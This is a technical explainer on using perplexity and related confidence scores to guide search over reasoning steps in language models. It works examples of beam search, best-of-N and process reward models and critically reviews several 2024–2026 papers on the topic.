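# Perplexity as a guide to search over reasoning steps: how much it says about each step

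## How perplexity scores a reasoning step and how search uses the score

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity means the model assigned the text's words higher probability. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2025) traces the measure to 1977 work on speech recognition by Frederick Jelinek and colleagues, and it has since become a standard score for language models. More recently, researchers have tried using it to choose among the possible next steps a model produces as it works through a problem in writing. The model already computes a probability for every word it writes, so scoring the steps takes almost no extra computation. Researchers disagree about whether low perplexity identifies correct steps or mostly smoothly worded ones.

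### Tokens, traces and steps

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. For each new token, it processes the prompt and the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws the next token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Papers in this literature commonly use 0.6 to 0.8, at which repeated runs on the same problem produce different text. Search needs this variation because it works by choosing among different continuations.

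When a prompt asks a model to reason, it writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that leads to an answer. The whole chain, from question to final answer, is a reasoning trace. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, write the probability of a trace $R$ for a problem $x$ as a product over its steps:

$$P(R \mid x) = \prod_t P(s^t \mid x, s^1, \ldots, s^{t-1})$$

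This has the same form as the product over single tokens, which is why search methods designed for tokens carry over to steps.

The boundary between steps is a convention that varies between papers. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, end a step at a double line break and keep each step between 5 and 300 tokens. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, instruct the model to label its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and split the text at those labels. Others treat each paragraph or sentence as a step. The choice matters because a 300-token step can contain several separate claims, all of which share a single score.

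### Perplexity, worked by hand

For a step $s$ made of $m$ tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

$$\text{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(s_i \mid \text{all earlier text})\right)$$

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a step probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms are about −0.105, −0.223, −0.693 and −0.105, which average −0.28. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, or about 1.33. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.33 equally likely tokens at each position. The token with probability 0.5 accounts for over 60% of the sum of the logarithms.

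The inverse of 1.33 is about 0.75, which is the geometric mean of the four probabilities. Papers usually report this number as "confidence", though the word can also mean any score computed from the model's output probabilities. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) point out in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that perplexity and average log-probability always agree on which candidate is the most certain. The inverse of perplexity agrees with them too, so a search that simply keeps the best-scored candidates will keep the same ones with any of the three scores.

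### Which tokens go into the average

It makes a good deal of difference which stretch of text the average covers, and papers that score steps by perplexity cover different stretches.

Perplexity can be computed over only the tokens of the new step. *Guided by Gut* (Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence over these tokens, though as an average log-probability. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole text up to and including the new step, with the prompt included. Kang, Zhao and Song average over all the tokens of a finished trace, while Ma, Yuan and colleagues average over its steps. Such an average can rank complete solutions, but it comes too late to guide the choice of a next step.

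The new-step score and the whole-text score can rank the same two candidates differently. Suppose the existing text has 96 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.10. One candidate is the four-token step from the worked example, at −0.28 per token, and the other is a 40-token step at −0.20 per token. The longer step has the lower new-step perplexity, 1.22 against 1.33. But the shorter step gives the lower whole-text perplexity, 1.11 against 1.14, because it adds fewer tokens to a text whose average log-probability is higher than either step's. A finding about whole-text perplexity therefore may not hold for new-step perplexity, or vice versa.

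Two further usages can mislead. The quantity that Ma and colleagues label "PPL" leaves out the exponential and uses the probability of the most likely token at each position, even when the model writes a different one. Cui and colleagues delete a step from a worked solution and see how much the perplexity of the result changes. This measures how much the model relies on the step, not whether the step is sound, meaning that it follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

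### Entropy and self-certainty

Perplexity is computed only from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, while two other common scores use the whole distribution over possible tokens at each position.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. For one position, with $p_j$ the probability of vocabulary token $j$ and $V$ the size of the vocabulary,

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_j \log p_j$$

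and the entropy of a step is the average over its tokens. High entropy means low confidence, so researchers use its negative or its reciprocal as the score.

Self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues introduced, measures how far the distribution is from uniform, that is, from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For one position, in the same notation as for entropy,

$$C = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_j$$

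and the self-certainty of a step, or of a longer text, is again the average over its tokens. Higher is more certain. Kang and colleagues applied it to complete responses, and Legrand and colleagues apply the same formula to one step at a time.

An example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows how the scores can differ. At position A, the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%. At position B, it gives them 50%, 49.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. Suppose the model writes the first token in both cases.

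| | Position A | Position B | More certain position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the written token | 1.06 | 2.00 | A |
| Entropy | 0.29 | 0.71 | A |
| Self-certainty | 1.56 | 2.42 | B |

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens with near-zero probability barely affect it. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so in a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, these unlikely tokens make up nearly the entire score. Self-certainty therefore mostly measures how close to zero their probabilities are.

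Unlike entropy and self-certainty, perplexity depends on which token is sampled. If the model samples one of the 2% tokens at position A, that token's perplexity is 50, but the entropy and self-certainty at that position don't change.

### One round of beam search

Beam search extends several partial traces at once and, after each step, keeps only the best-scored ones. In ordinary text generation, each extension is a single token. Xie and colleagues made each extension a whole reasoning step. They sampled $n$ next steps for each of $k$ partial traces, or beams, then cut the resulting $nk$ candidates back to $k$. Their score combined the probability the model assigned to a step with the same model's answer to a multiple-choice question about whether the step was correct.

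Cui and colleagues use this word problem as an illustration. A class has 40 students. One tenth are absent, three quarters of those present are in the classroom, and the rest are in the canteen. How many are in the canteen? The correct steps give 4 students absent, 36 present, 27 in the classroom and 9 in the canteen.

Suppose the beam width is two and the search holds two partial traces. Beam A is "One tenth of 40 is 4, so 4 are absent." Beam B is "Three quarters of 40 is 30, so 30 are in the classroom", which is wrong because it ignores the absent students. The model writes two continuations for each beam, giving four candidates. The confidence scores in this example are invented.

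| Beam | Candidate next step | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 − 4 = 36 students are present | 0.75 | kept |
| A | Three quarters of 40 is 30, so 30 are in the classroom | 0.70 | dropped |
| B | 40 − 30 = 10 students are in the canteen | 0.81 | kept |
| B | 30 − 4 = 26 students are in the classroom | 0.62 | dropped |

The search keeps the two highest-scoring traces and starts the next round from them. Here the correct trace ranks second, behind one whose subtraction rests on a false premise. If the correct trace had scored 0.69 instead of 0.75, both of the traces kept would have contained the classroom error. The search does not return to dropped traces, so the model could then have reached the right answer only by correcting the error in a later step.

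This search has many variants. Dalal and colleagues have each of $k$ beams produce $k$ continuations, so the pool grows with the square of the width, up to 16 candidates at a width of four. Legrand and colleagues keep a single trace, sample two, four or eight next steps, append the one with the highest self-certainty and repeat for at most 40 steps. In the standard version, one step with a very high score can make the whole search follow a single trace, according to *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a practical guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. To prevent this, the guide uses diverse verifier tree search, which splits the beams into groups and compares candidates only within each group.

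### Choosing among finished traces

Best-of-N and majority voting choose only after the model has written complete traces. Best-of-N generates $N$ traces and uses a score to select one. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, selects the most common final answer without using a score.

Suppose five traces for the canteen problem end in 9, 10, 9, 6 and 9, with average confidences of 0.78, 0.86, 0.74, 0.65 and 0.80. Majority voting returns 9, which is correct. Best-of-5 by confidence returns 10, because the most confident trace is wrong. A weighted vote adds up the confidences of the traces that reach each answer, giving 2.32 for 9 and 0.86 for 10, so it also returns 9.

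If a scorer rates individual steps, best-of-N also needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score for the trace. Ma and colleagues take the average. Kang and colleagues report that reward models often take the minimum, on the reasoning that one bad step is enough to ruin a solution. Hugging Face compared several rules and got the best results by using only the last step's score.

Majority voting needs only more samples, so it is the natural baseline for any confidence score. A score that cannot beat it is of little use on problems with a short final answer. But majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most code, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake in most of its traces. In Hugging Face's tests with a small Llama model, its gains began to level off after about 64 traces.

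### Process reward models and what they cost

The established way to score steps is to use a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to judge whether each step of a trace is correct. It scores a candidate step given the problem and the earlier steps. With a good scorer, search over steps can match the accuracy of best-of-N on a much smaller budget. In Hugging Face's tests, PRM-guided beam search with a budget of 4 was as accurate as best-of-N with 16 traces.

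A PRM first needs training data, which can come from human annotators who label every step of a solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper method, in which the model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step's value is the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If 8 of 10 attempts that continue from "36 students are present" reach the right answer, 9, that step gets a value of 0.8. This method needs no annotators but takes a great deal of computation. It also trains the PRM to estimate how likely this particular model is to succeed from that step. A faulty step can therefore score high if the model usually corrects it, and a sound step early in a hard problem can score low.

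A PRM also takes extra memory to run. Kang and colleagues note that reward models often need about as many parameters as the model they judge. In a comparison by Ghasemabadi and colleagues, searching with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a PRM of seven or eight billion parameters used 19 to 25 gigabytes of GPU memory, while searching with the small model's own confidence used 4 to 5 gigabytes. PRMs can also become unreliable on text unlike their training data, and a search can exploit their errors by finding wrong steps that score well.

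This explains the appeal of training-free scores, which need no further training of the model and no separately trained scorer. Perplexity is the simplest such score. If it worked even moderately well in place of a PRM, much of this expense would be unnecessary.

### AUROC: measuring whether a score separates steps

Final accuracy tests a step score only indirectly, since it also depends on the model and the search method. A more direct test is to check how well the score ranks steps already labelled sound or faulty. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound step scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one.

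Suppose three sound steps have confidences of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and two faulty steps have 0.80 and 0.50. There are six pairs of one sound and one faulty step. The sound step scores higher in all but two of them (0.75 against 0.80 and 0.60 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for perplexity (with its direction reversed), average log-probability and inverse perplexity.

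AUROC figures can mislead as evidence about search in two ways. First, the labels may come from a model. Ma and colleagues use a PRM's verdicts, so their figures strictly measure agreement with that PRM. Second, AUROC usually pools steps from a whole dataset, whereas beam search compares candidates for the same problem at the same point. Easy problems have a larger share of sound steps, so a score that was merely high on easy problems and low on hard ones could have a respectable AUROC and still be useless for choosing among four candidates for the next step.

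### Three positions

Legrand and colleagues argue that a model's own confidence is good enough to guide a search over steps. Ghasemabadi and colleagues argue the same, but they first fine-tune the model so that its confidence tracks correctness better. Dalal and colleagues argue that perplexity is too noisy for single steps, so a wider search guided by it brings no benefit and can lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that the model's internal states contain information about which steps are wrong, but that perplexity in its current form captures that information poorly.

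## The case for letting a model's own confidence steer search

Ghasemabadi and colleagues claim that the probability a model assigns to a reasoning step "implicitly encodes" the model's own estimate of the step's value. Legrand and colleagues similarly assume that a well-trained model is more likely to be right when it is more confident. If this holds for single steps, a search can use the model's own probabilities instead of a process reward model (PRM).

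Such a score takes almost no extra compute. It could also guide a search on open-ended questions, where majority voting doesn't work and often nobody has trained a verifier. Legrand and colleagues also suggest that small models may already contain the information needed to solve a problem, but fail to retrieve it when they write the most probable token at every position. A formal theory underlies this idea of hidden knowledge.

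### Likelihood as a self-reward

Self-training can't create information that a model lacks, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model could still improve without outside feedback, because checking a response can be easier than finding one. Finding the most probable response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, so there is probably no efficient method that always works, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. A model may therefore give its highest probability to a good response that it rarely writes.

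Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The self-reward in the theory is the logarithm of that probability:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Huang and colleagues use "sharpening" for any procedure that shifts a model towards responses with high self-reward. The simplest is best-of-N with likelihood as the score. They also study fine-tuning the model on the responses selected this way, so that it learns to write them directly.

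The proofs concern how much sampling it takes to find the most likely response, or to learn to write it, and not whether that response is correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a "tacit assumption" that the most likely response is a useful form of hidden knowledge.

The theory has other conditions too. One is coverage, meaning that the model must already write the likeliest response reasonably often. With $y^*(x)$ for that response, the coverage coefficient is

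$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

If the likeliest response has a probability of 1 in 20 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. For methods that only sample responses and read their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Any exact wording of a long chain of thought has a tiny probability, so Huang and colleagues also prove weaker versions of their results in which responses nearly as likely as the likeliest one also count. Their reinforcement-learning method also requires the likeliest response to be more probable than every other by some fixed factor, because training can't easily separate two responses that are almost equally probable.

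They tested the central assumption by sampling up to 50 responses per question from seven models, including several small Phi models and GPT-3.5, on mathematics, logic and college science. Keeping the most likely response beat taking one at random for every model and task. It also beat greedy decoding, which always writes the most probable token, in some but not all combinations of model and dataset, including at least one for each model and each dataset. Gains usually levelled off at 10 or 20 samples.

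Huang and colleagues give two reasons why accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. Some models did so poorly on the task that their likelihoods were a bad guide, and in other cases the selection favoured short responses that left out useful reasoning. This preference comes from adding up log-probabilities without dividing by length. A 40-token response averaging −0.20 per token has a total of −8, while a 100-token response averaging −0.10 totals −10. Selecting by total therefore picks the short one, although its perplexity is higher. When Huang and colleagues divided by length, which ranks responses exactly as perplexity does, the gains were generally larger.

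There is decent evidence for using perplexity to choose among finished responses, though that has its own complications. Choosing single steps is a different problem, because the most likely first step may not begin the most likely trace. Suppose step A has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while step B has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. The trace through A has a probability of 0.18 and the trace through B 0.36, but a search that keeps only the more likely first step discards B. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for tokens. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most likely response only if that response has a probability above one half. Their theory makes it reasonable to hope that step-level confidence works, but this still needs to be tested.

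### How Guided by Gut searches

Ghasemabadi and colleagues ran such a test. Their method, Guided by Gut, scores a candidate step $s$ by exactly the inverse of its own perplexity, $C(s) = 1/\text{PPL}(s)$. This definition comes from the version that Ghasemabadi and colleagues published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the preprint of May 2025, Ghasemabadi and colleagues had used the average log-probability. The difference matters because the method adds a second term, so the scale of the first one affects the ranking:

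$$r(s) = C(s) + \lambda N(s)$$

Here $N$ is novelty, the proportion of the candidate's tokens that are new to the reasoning so far, and $\lambda$ is a weight, normally 0.5. The term is meant to encourage exploration. It also counts against steps that mostly repeat earlier text, which tend to have very low perplexity. Suppose one candidate restates the previous line with a confidence of 0.88 and a novelty of 0.10, while another does a new calculation with a confidence of 0.80 and a novelty of 0.40. The rewards are 0.93 and 1.00, so the search chooses the calculation despite its higher perplexity.

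The search is a version of diverse verifier tree search. A budget of 32 paths with a beam width of 2 gives 16 independent subtrees. In each subtree, the model writes two candidate steps, the search appends the one with the higher reward, and the model continues from there. A subtree stops when it reaches a final answer. If it nears its step or token limit, the search inserts "Final Answer" to make the model conclude.

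The finished subtrees then vote, each with a weight based on the confidence of its last $k$ steps, with later steps counting for more:

$$C(R) = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l \cdot C(s_{T-k+l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the trace. If $k$ is 3 and the last three steps have confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the weight is (0.7 + 1.6 + 2.7)/6, or about 0.83.

The vote makes it harder to tell how much perplexity contributes to the results. A search that chose randomly between the two candidates at every step would still produce 16 finished traces, and voting over 16 traces is a strong method on its own.

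### What untrained confidence achieves

The best result for the method without any fine-tuning comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. Ghasemabadi and colleagues ran the same tree search with four scores. Three came from process reward models (PRMs) of seven or eight billion parameters, and the fourth was the model's own confidence plus novelty. AMC23 is a set of 40 questions from an American high-school competition, and MATH500 has 500 more varied competition problems.

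| Score guiding the search | AMC23, 16 paths | MATH500, 16 paths | AMC23, 32 paths | MATH500, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 58.3% | 79.1% | 60.0% | 81.1% |
| RLHFlow PRM | 60.0% | 79.0% | 61.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM | 62.5% | 79.5% | 63.3% | 82.0% |
| Own confidence and novelty | 63.3% | 78.9% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

With 32 paths, the search took 0.2 minutes per question when guided by the model's own confidence and about 1.5 minutes when guided by a PRM. Accuracy was roughly equal, so this is a good result for a score that needed no training.

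The lead on AMC23 means little, though. One question is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the gap between 63.3% and 62.5% is about a third of a question, averaged over runs. If we treat the 40 questions as a random sample, the standard error of an accuracy near 63% is about 7.6 points. All four searches were run on the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that, but not enough to rank them. MATH500 is more informative, and confidence came last there in both columns. Doubling the budget from 16 to 32 paths added 1.1 points for confidence and between 1.7 and 2.5 points for the PRMs.

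A larger problem is that the table has no control for voting, a row in which the model writes 16 or 32 traces and takes the most common answer. If voting alone would have scored about 63% on AMC23 and 79% on MATH500, neither the PRMs nor the confidence score contributed much, and we could learn almost nothing about confidence from their nearly equal results.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues do compare confidence-guided search with majority voting on another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to write long chains of thought from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On AIME24, 30 hard problems from an American invitational competition, majority voting over 32 traces averaged 52.2%, and search guided by the untrained model's confidence averaged 54.5%. That difference is less than one question out of 30, and the best single run of majority voting reached 56.7%. The search does have the advantage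 of keeping only half as many traces in memory.

The result on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, is less encouraging. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% of the problems by writing a single solution, and 16.5% with a simple two-beam search guided by raw confidence. A confidence score ought to be most useful on this kind of task, because it is hard to choose between programs by vote.

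This may be because the model was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Before any fine-tuning, its mean confidence was 0.97 on outputs with a correct answer and 0.95 on outputs with a wrong one. These are averages over whole outputs, so they could hide a more useful difference between two candidates at the same point. Still, a gap of 0.02 gives a search little basis for choosing between candidates. The gap was wider in the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, at 0.96 against 0.82, so part of the problem may be specific to very small models.

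### Calibrating confidence with reinforcement learning

Ghasemabadi and colleagues respond to this overconfidence by fine-tuning the model. They take 817 mathematics problems with known answers and have the model write eight solutions to each. A solution whose trace has confidence $C$, computed from its last steps as in the vote, earns the reward

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + C^4 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 1 - 10\,C^4 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

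The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward with the average for the eight solutions and makes the better solutions more likely. At a confidence of 0.95, a correct solution gets a reward of about 1.8 and a wrong one about −7.1. At a confidence of 0.5, the rewards are about 1.1 and 0.4. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore large mainly when the model's confidence is high, and the model can reduce it by writing doubtful solutions with lower confidence.

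As intended, the fine-tuning lowered both models' confidence on wrong outputs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, mean confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.88 on wrong outputs, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 on correct ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.82 to 0.69 on wrong outputs. A simpler reward, linear in $C$ and without the factor of 10, lowered the smaller model's confidence on wrong outputs only to 0.91.

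Accuracy improved too. The following averages for the small model on AIME24 all come from the same search with 32 paths.

| Fine-tuning before the search | AIME24 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.9% |
| Confidence reward without the penalty for wrong answers | 54.0% |
| Full confidence reward | 58.9% |

Ordinary training on correct answers barely helped, so the improvement probably comes from better-calibrated confidence and not just from extra practice at mathematics. With only 30 questions the evidence is still limited, but this comparison is the paper's most direct support for the role of confidence.

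With fine-tuning, the method is no longer training-free. The fine-tuning takes only about a day on two high-end GPUs, and the search still needs no PRM, but fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and a set of problems whose answers a program can check. Needing checkable problems weakens the claim that confidence works where no verifier exists, unless calibration learned on those problems carries over to others. The evidence for such transfer is the LiveCodeBench result, where calibration on mathematics alone raised the score from 16.5% to 20.1%. Ghasemabadi and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned model does on LiveCodeBench without search, so some of that gain may come from improved programming ability rather than better guidance of the search.

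The reward also depends only on final answers. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, training lowers the model's confidence in a sound late step along with the faulty ones. Training therefore pushes confidence towards predicting whether a trace will succeed, which is related to whether a step is sound but isn't the same.

The gain from calibrated search over plain voting depends heavily on the model. These averages compare calibrated search with 32 paths to majority voting over 32 traces.

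| Model and method | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, majority voting | 52.2% | 34.4% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| 1.5B, calibrated search | 58.9% | 37.5% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 7B, majority voting | 72.2% | 51.1% | 96.1% | 92.5% |
| 7B, calibrated search | 71.7% | 52.5% | 96.3% | 94.1% |

The larger model's confidence separates right from wrong outputs much better, yet search improved its results less. Neither model had much room to improve on MATH500, but the 7-billion-parameter model still missed about half the questions on AIME25, and search raised its score there by only 1.4 points. The main benefit for that model is lower memory use, since search needs about half as much memory as voting to store data on earlier tokens.

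Ghasemabadi and colleagues make a stronger claim, that search lets the 1.5-billion-parameter model match a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that writes a single trace. On AIME24, they compare 66.7% for the smaller model with 66.9% for the larger one. But the 66.7% is the best of four runs, and the average over those runs is the 58.9% in the table.

### Novelty, beam width and a failure

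Further experiments varied parts of the search, using the calibrated 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME24. Removing the novelty term lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 57.5%, so confidence accounts for most of the result. Doubling the weight on novelty from 0.5 to 1 lowered accuracy to 51.9%. Measuring novelty by the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, instead of by the cruder token count gave 58.4%, so the token count is good enough.

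Beam width had a much larger effect. With the total fixed at 32 paths, accuracy fell from 58.9% with two candidates per choice to 47.0% with four and 44.0% with eight. If confidence were a reliable score for steps, accuracy should rise with more candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good step. Ghasemabadi and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to lost diversity. Widening the beam reduces the number of subtrees from 16 to 8 to 4, which leaves far fewer traces for the final vote.

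That could well be right, but the same numbers also fit an explanation less favorable to confidence-guided search. The most confident of eight candidates is more likely to have misplaced confidence than the most confident of two, and Dalal and colleagues argue that noise in perplexity makes wider search harmful for this reason. An experiment that widened the beam while keeping 16 subtrees would separate the two effects. So far, Guided by Gut works best when it uses confidence to choose between only two candidates and a later vote can correct bad choices.

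Ghasemabadi and colleagues print a full trace of these choices for a problem that ends with adding two weights, 263 and 186 pounds, which makes 449. At the second step, the candidate with a confidence of 0.89 continues to a final answer and gets 459, while the other, at 0.88, stops earlier and makes no mistake. At the fifth step, a candidate that arrives at 459 again scores higher than one that arrives at 449, by 0.79 to 0.73. A correct addition doesn't score higher until the seventh step, by 0.82 to 0.68. They present this as confidence leading the model to correct itself, which it eventually did, but an elementary arithmetic error had first scored higher than the correct sum. They acknowledge that confidence does not verify whether a step is correct.

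### Choosing each step by self-certainty

Legrand and colleagues (March 2026) offer a cleaner test in one respect. They keep a single trace and take no vote at the end, so any gain must come from the choice of steps. They also do no fine-tuning. But they use self-certainty as the score, not perplexity, so their results support steering by confidence in general without showing that perplexity would work as well.

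The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. The test problems were MATH500 and 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the latter in both English and Danish translation. The baselines were greedy decoding and majority voting over two, four or eight complete traces, to match the number of candidates per step.

They report that choosing steps by self-certainty consistently matched or beat both alternatives on MATH500, and that two candidates per step were enough to see a gain. They describe their bar charts of accuracy a little more cautiously, writing that self-certainty equalled or beat majority voting "in several instances". On the word problems, it beat majority voting in most cases. The only improvement they quantify is for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in Danish, where accuracy rose to as much as four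 times that of greedy decoding. Accuracy can quadruple only if it starts low, and the gain may partly reflect a small model recovering from garbled output in a language it handles badly.

Majority voting is also a weak baseline at these sample sizes. With two traces, the vote is either unanimous or tied, so it does no better on average than one trace chosen at random. The comparison at eight traces is the meaningful one, though eight is still far fewer than the 32 or 64 that Ghasemabadi and colleagues used in their experiments.

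Legrand and colleagues found that choosing among candidate steps gave the best accuracy when limited to the first few steps. They tested the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 problems from MATH500, sampling 16 candidates per step and varying how many steps used selection before the model continued without it. The first one or two steps accounted for most of the gain, and choosing at every step, up to the maximum of 40, gave lower accuracy than stopping early. To reduce compute, they then ran all five models with 16 candidates for the first three steps only.

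They interpret this to mean that the early steps set the plan, and that a good plan largely decides the outcome. Other measurements fit this interpretation. Ordinary greedy traces that ended in a correct answer had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. Correct traces most often finished within five to ten steps, while wrong ones often ran to the limit with falling self-certainty. When search chose the steps, the best candidate's advantage over the others shrank as the trace went on, and it shrank faster in traces that ended correctly.

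Problem difficulty could explain some of this, since easy problems produce short, confident and correct traces whether or not confidence is informative about a given step. Early choices, starting with the first step, may also determine the format of the solution as well as its plan, because the prompt specifies a concise solution for simple problems and a numbered, step-by-step format for complex ones.

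Choosing every step by confidence worsened performance, which counts against the view that confidence measures a step's worth throughout a trace. If it did, the later choices would at worst have added little. Legrand and colleagues call this overoptimization, meaning that repeated selection for confidence eventually leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning. Their result suggests that a practical system should use confidence sparingly, near the start.

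### Low perplexity as a stand-in for consistency

The idea has also spread to tasks without an answer key. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, use it to produce training data, mostly for creative writing. Whenever the model writes a word that signals reconsideration, such as "wait" or "but", it generates several candidate next steps. The system computes the perplexity of the prompt, the text so far and the candidate together, and keeps the candidate with the lowest value. Jiang and colleagues call this the most "statistically probable and thus logically consistent" continuation, but they assume that consistency follows from probability and do not check the selected steps against any judgement of whether the reasoning is coherent.

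Jiang and colleagues show that traces selected by perplexity are useful training data. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on such traces scored 71.9 on a creative-writing benchmark, against 65.8 when another language model had selected the steps. It also did better on two of the three other writing tests and worse on the third. But they used language models to grade the writing, and such graders may reward smooth prose for its own sake, so these scores are weak evidence that low perplexity identifies sound reasoning.

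## The case that step-by-step perplexity is too noisy to steer search

Dalal and colleagues argued in March 2026 that perplexity is too noisy to guide a search over reasoning steps. They accept that correct paths may score a little better than wrong ones on average. But a search picks the best-scored candidate from a pool, and when scores are noisy, that candidate is often a wrong one that scored well by chance. A larger pool contains more wrong candidates that could do this. They derived a limit on how wide a search can usefully be, then ran the same beam search with perplexity and with a process reward model (PRM). Accuracy rose with the PRM but not with perplexity.

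### How noise inflates the best score

The argument treats the score of candidate $i$ as its true quality plus an error:

$$R_i = \mu_i + \epsilon_i$$

The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every candidate. Of the $n$ candidates in the pool, one is right and the other $n-1$ are wrong and equally bad. The right one is better than the others by $\Delta$.

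Suppose $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ are both 1, the pool has 16 candidates, and the wrong ones have a true quality of 0. Each wrong candidate scores 0 on average, but the highest of their 15 scores averages about 1.74. The right candidate has only one score, which averages 1, so at least one wrong candidate usually outscores it.

For large pools, the amount by which the best wrong candidate is overrated is roughly

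$$B \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

Dalal and colleagues reason that search can help only if the quality gap is larger than this, so that $\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives the largest useful pool:

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Their search has a pool of $k^2$ candidates at beam width $k$, so the largest useful width is $\sqrt{\hat{n}}$, rounded down.

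The pool and beam width depend only on the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$. A ratio of 1 gives a pool of 2.6 and a width of 1, which means no search. A ratio of 1.5 gives a pool of 4.1 and a width of 2, and a ratio of 2.33 gives a pool of 16.1 and a width of 4. Dalal and colleagues put the ratio for perplexity far below 1 and suggest that a trained PRM may reach 2.33. They advise improving the scorer before widening the beam, because the pool grows exponentially with the square of the ratio.

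The formula always allows a choice between two candidates, because $\hat{n}$ is above 2 whenever the right candidate is better at all. It gives a width of 1 only because a width of 2 already has a pool of four. Guided by Gut worked best when choosing between two continuations of a single trace, which is within the limit even for a very noisy score.

The formula is also stricter than the argument behind it requires, because the square-root approximation is poor for small pools. The approximation gives an overestimate of 1.48$\sigma$ for three wrong candidates and 2.33$\sigma$ for fifteen, while the exact averages are 0.85$\sigma$ and 1.74$\sigma$. With the exact values, a ratio of 1 would justify a width of 2, and a ratio of 1.75 a width of 4. Dalal and colleagues give a more accurate expression for the overestimate, but they derive the pool size from the square-root approximation.

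### Earlier work on overestimation

The idea that a maximum over noisy values is too high goes back to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), who described it in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied Q-learning, in which a program learns how valuable each action is by looking at the highest estimated value among the actions available next. If $n$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

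$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, the overestimate is two thirds of the largest possible error. The program then uses the inflated value to update its other estimates, so the error can build up over a long series of actions. In a simulated robot task, learning failed completely when the program gave nearly full weight to distant rewards.

A search over reasoning steps needs only the order of the scores. An inflated top score does no harm as long as the right candidate is still more likely than any other to have it.

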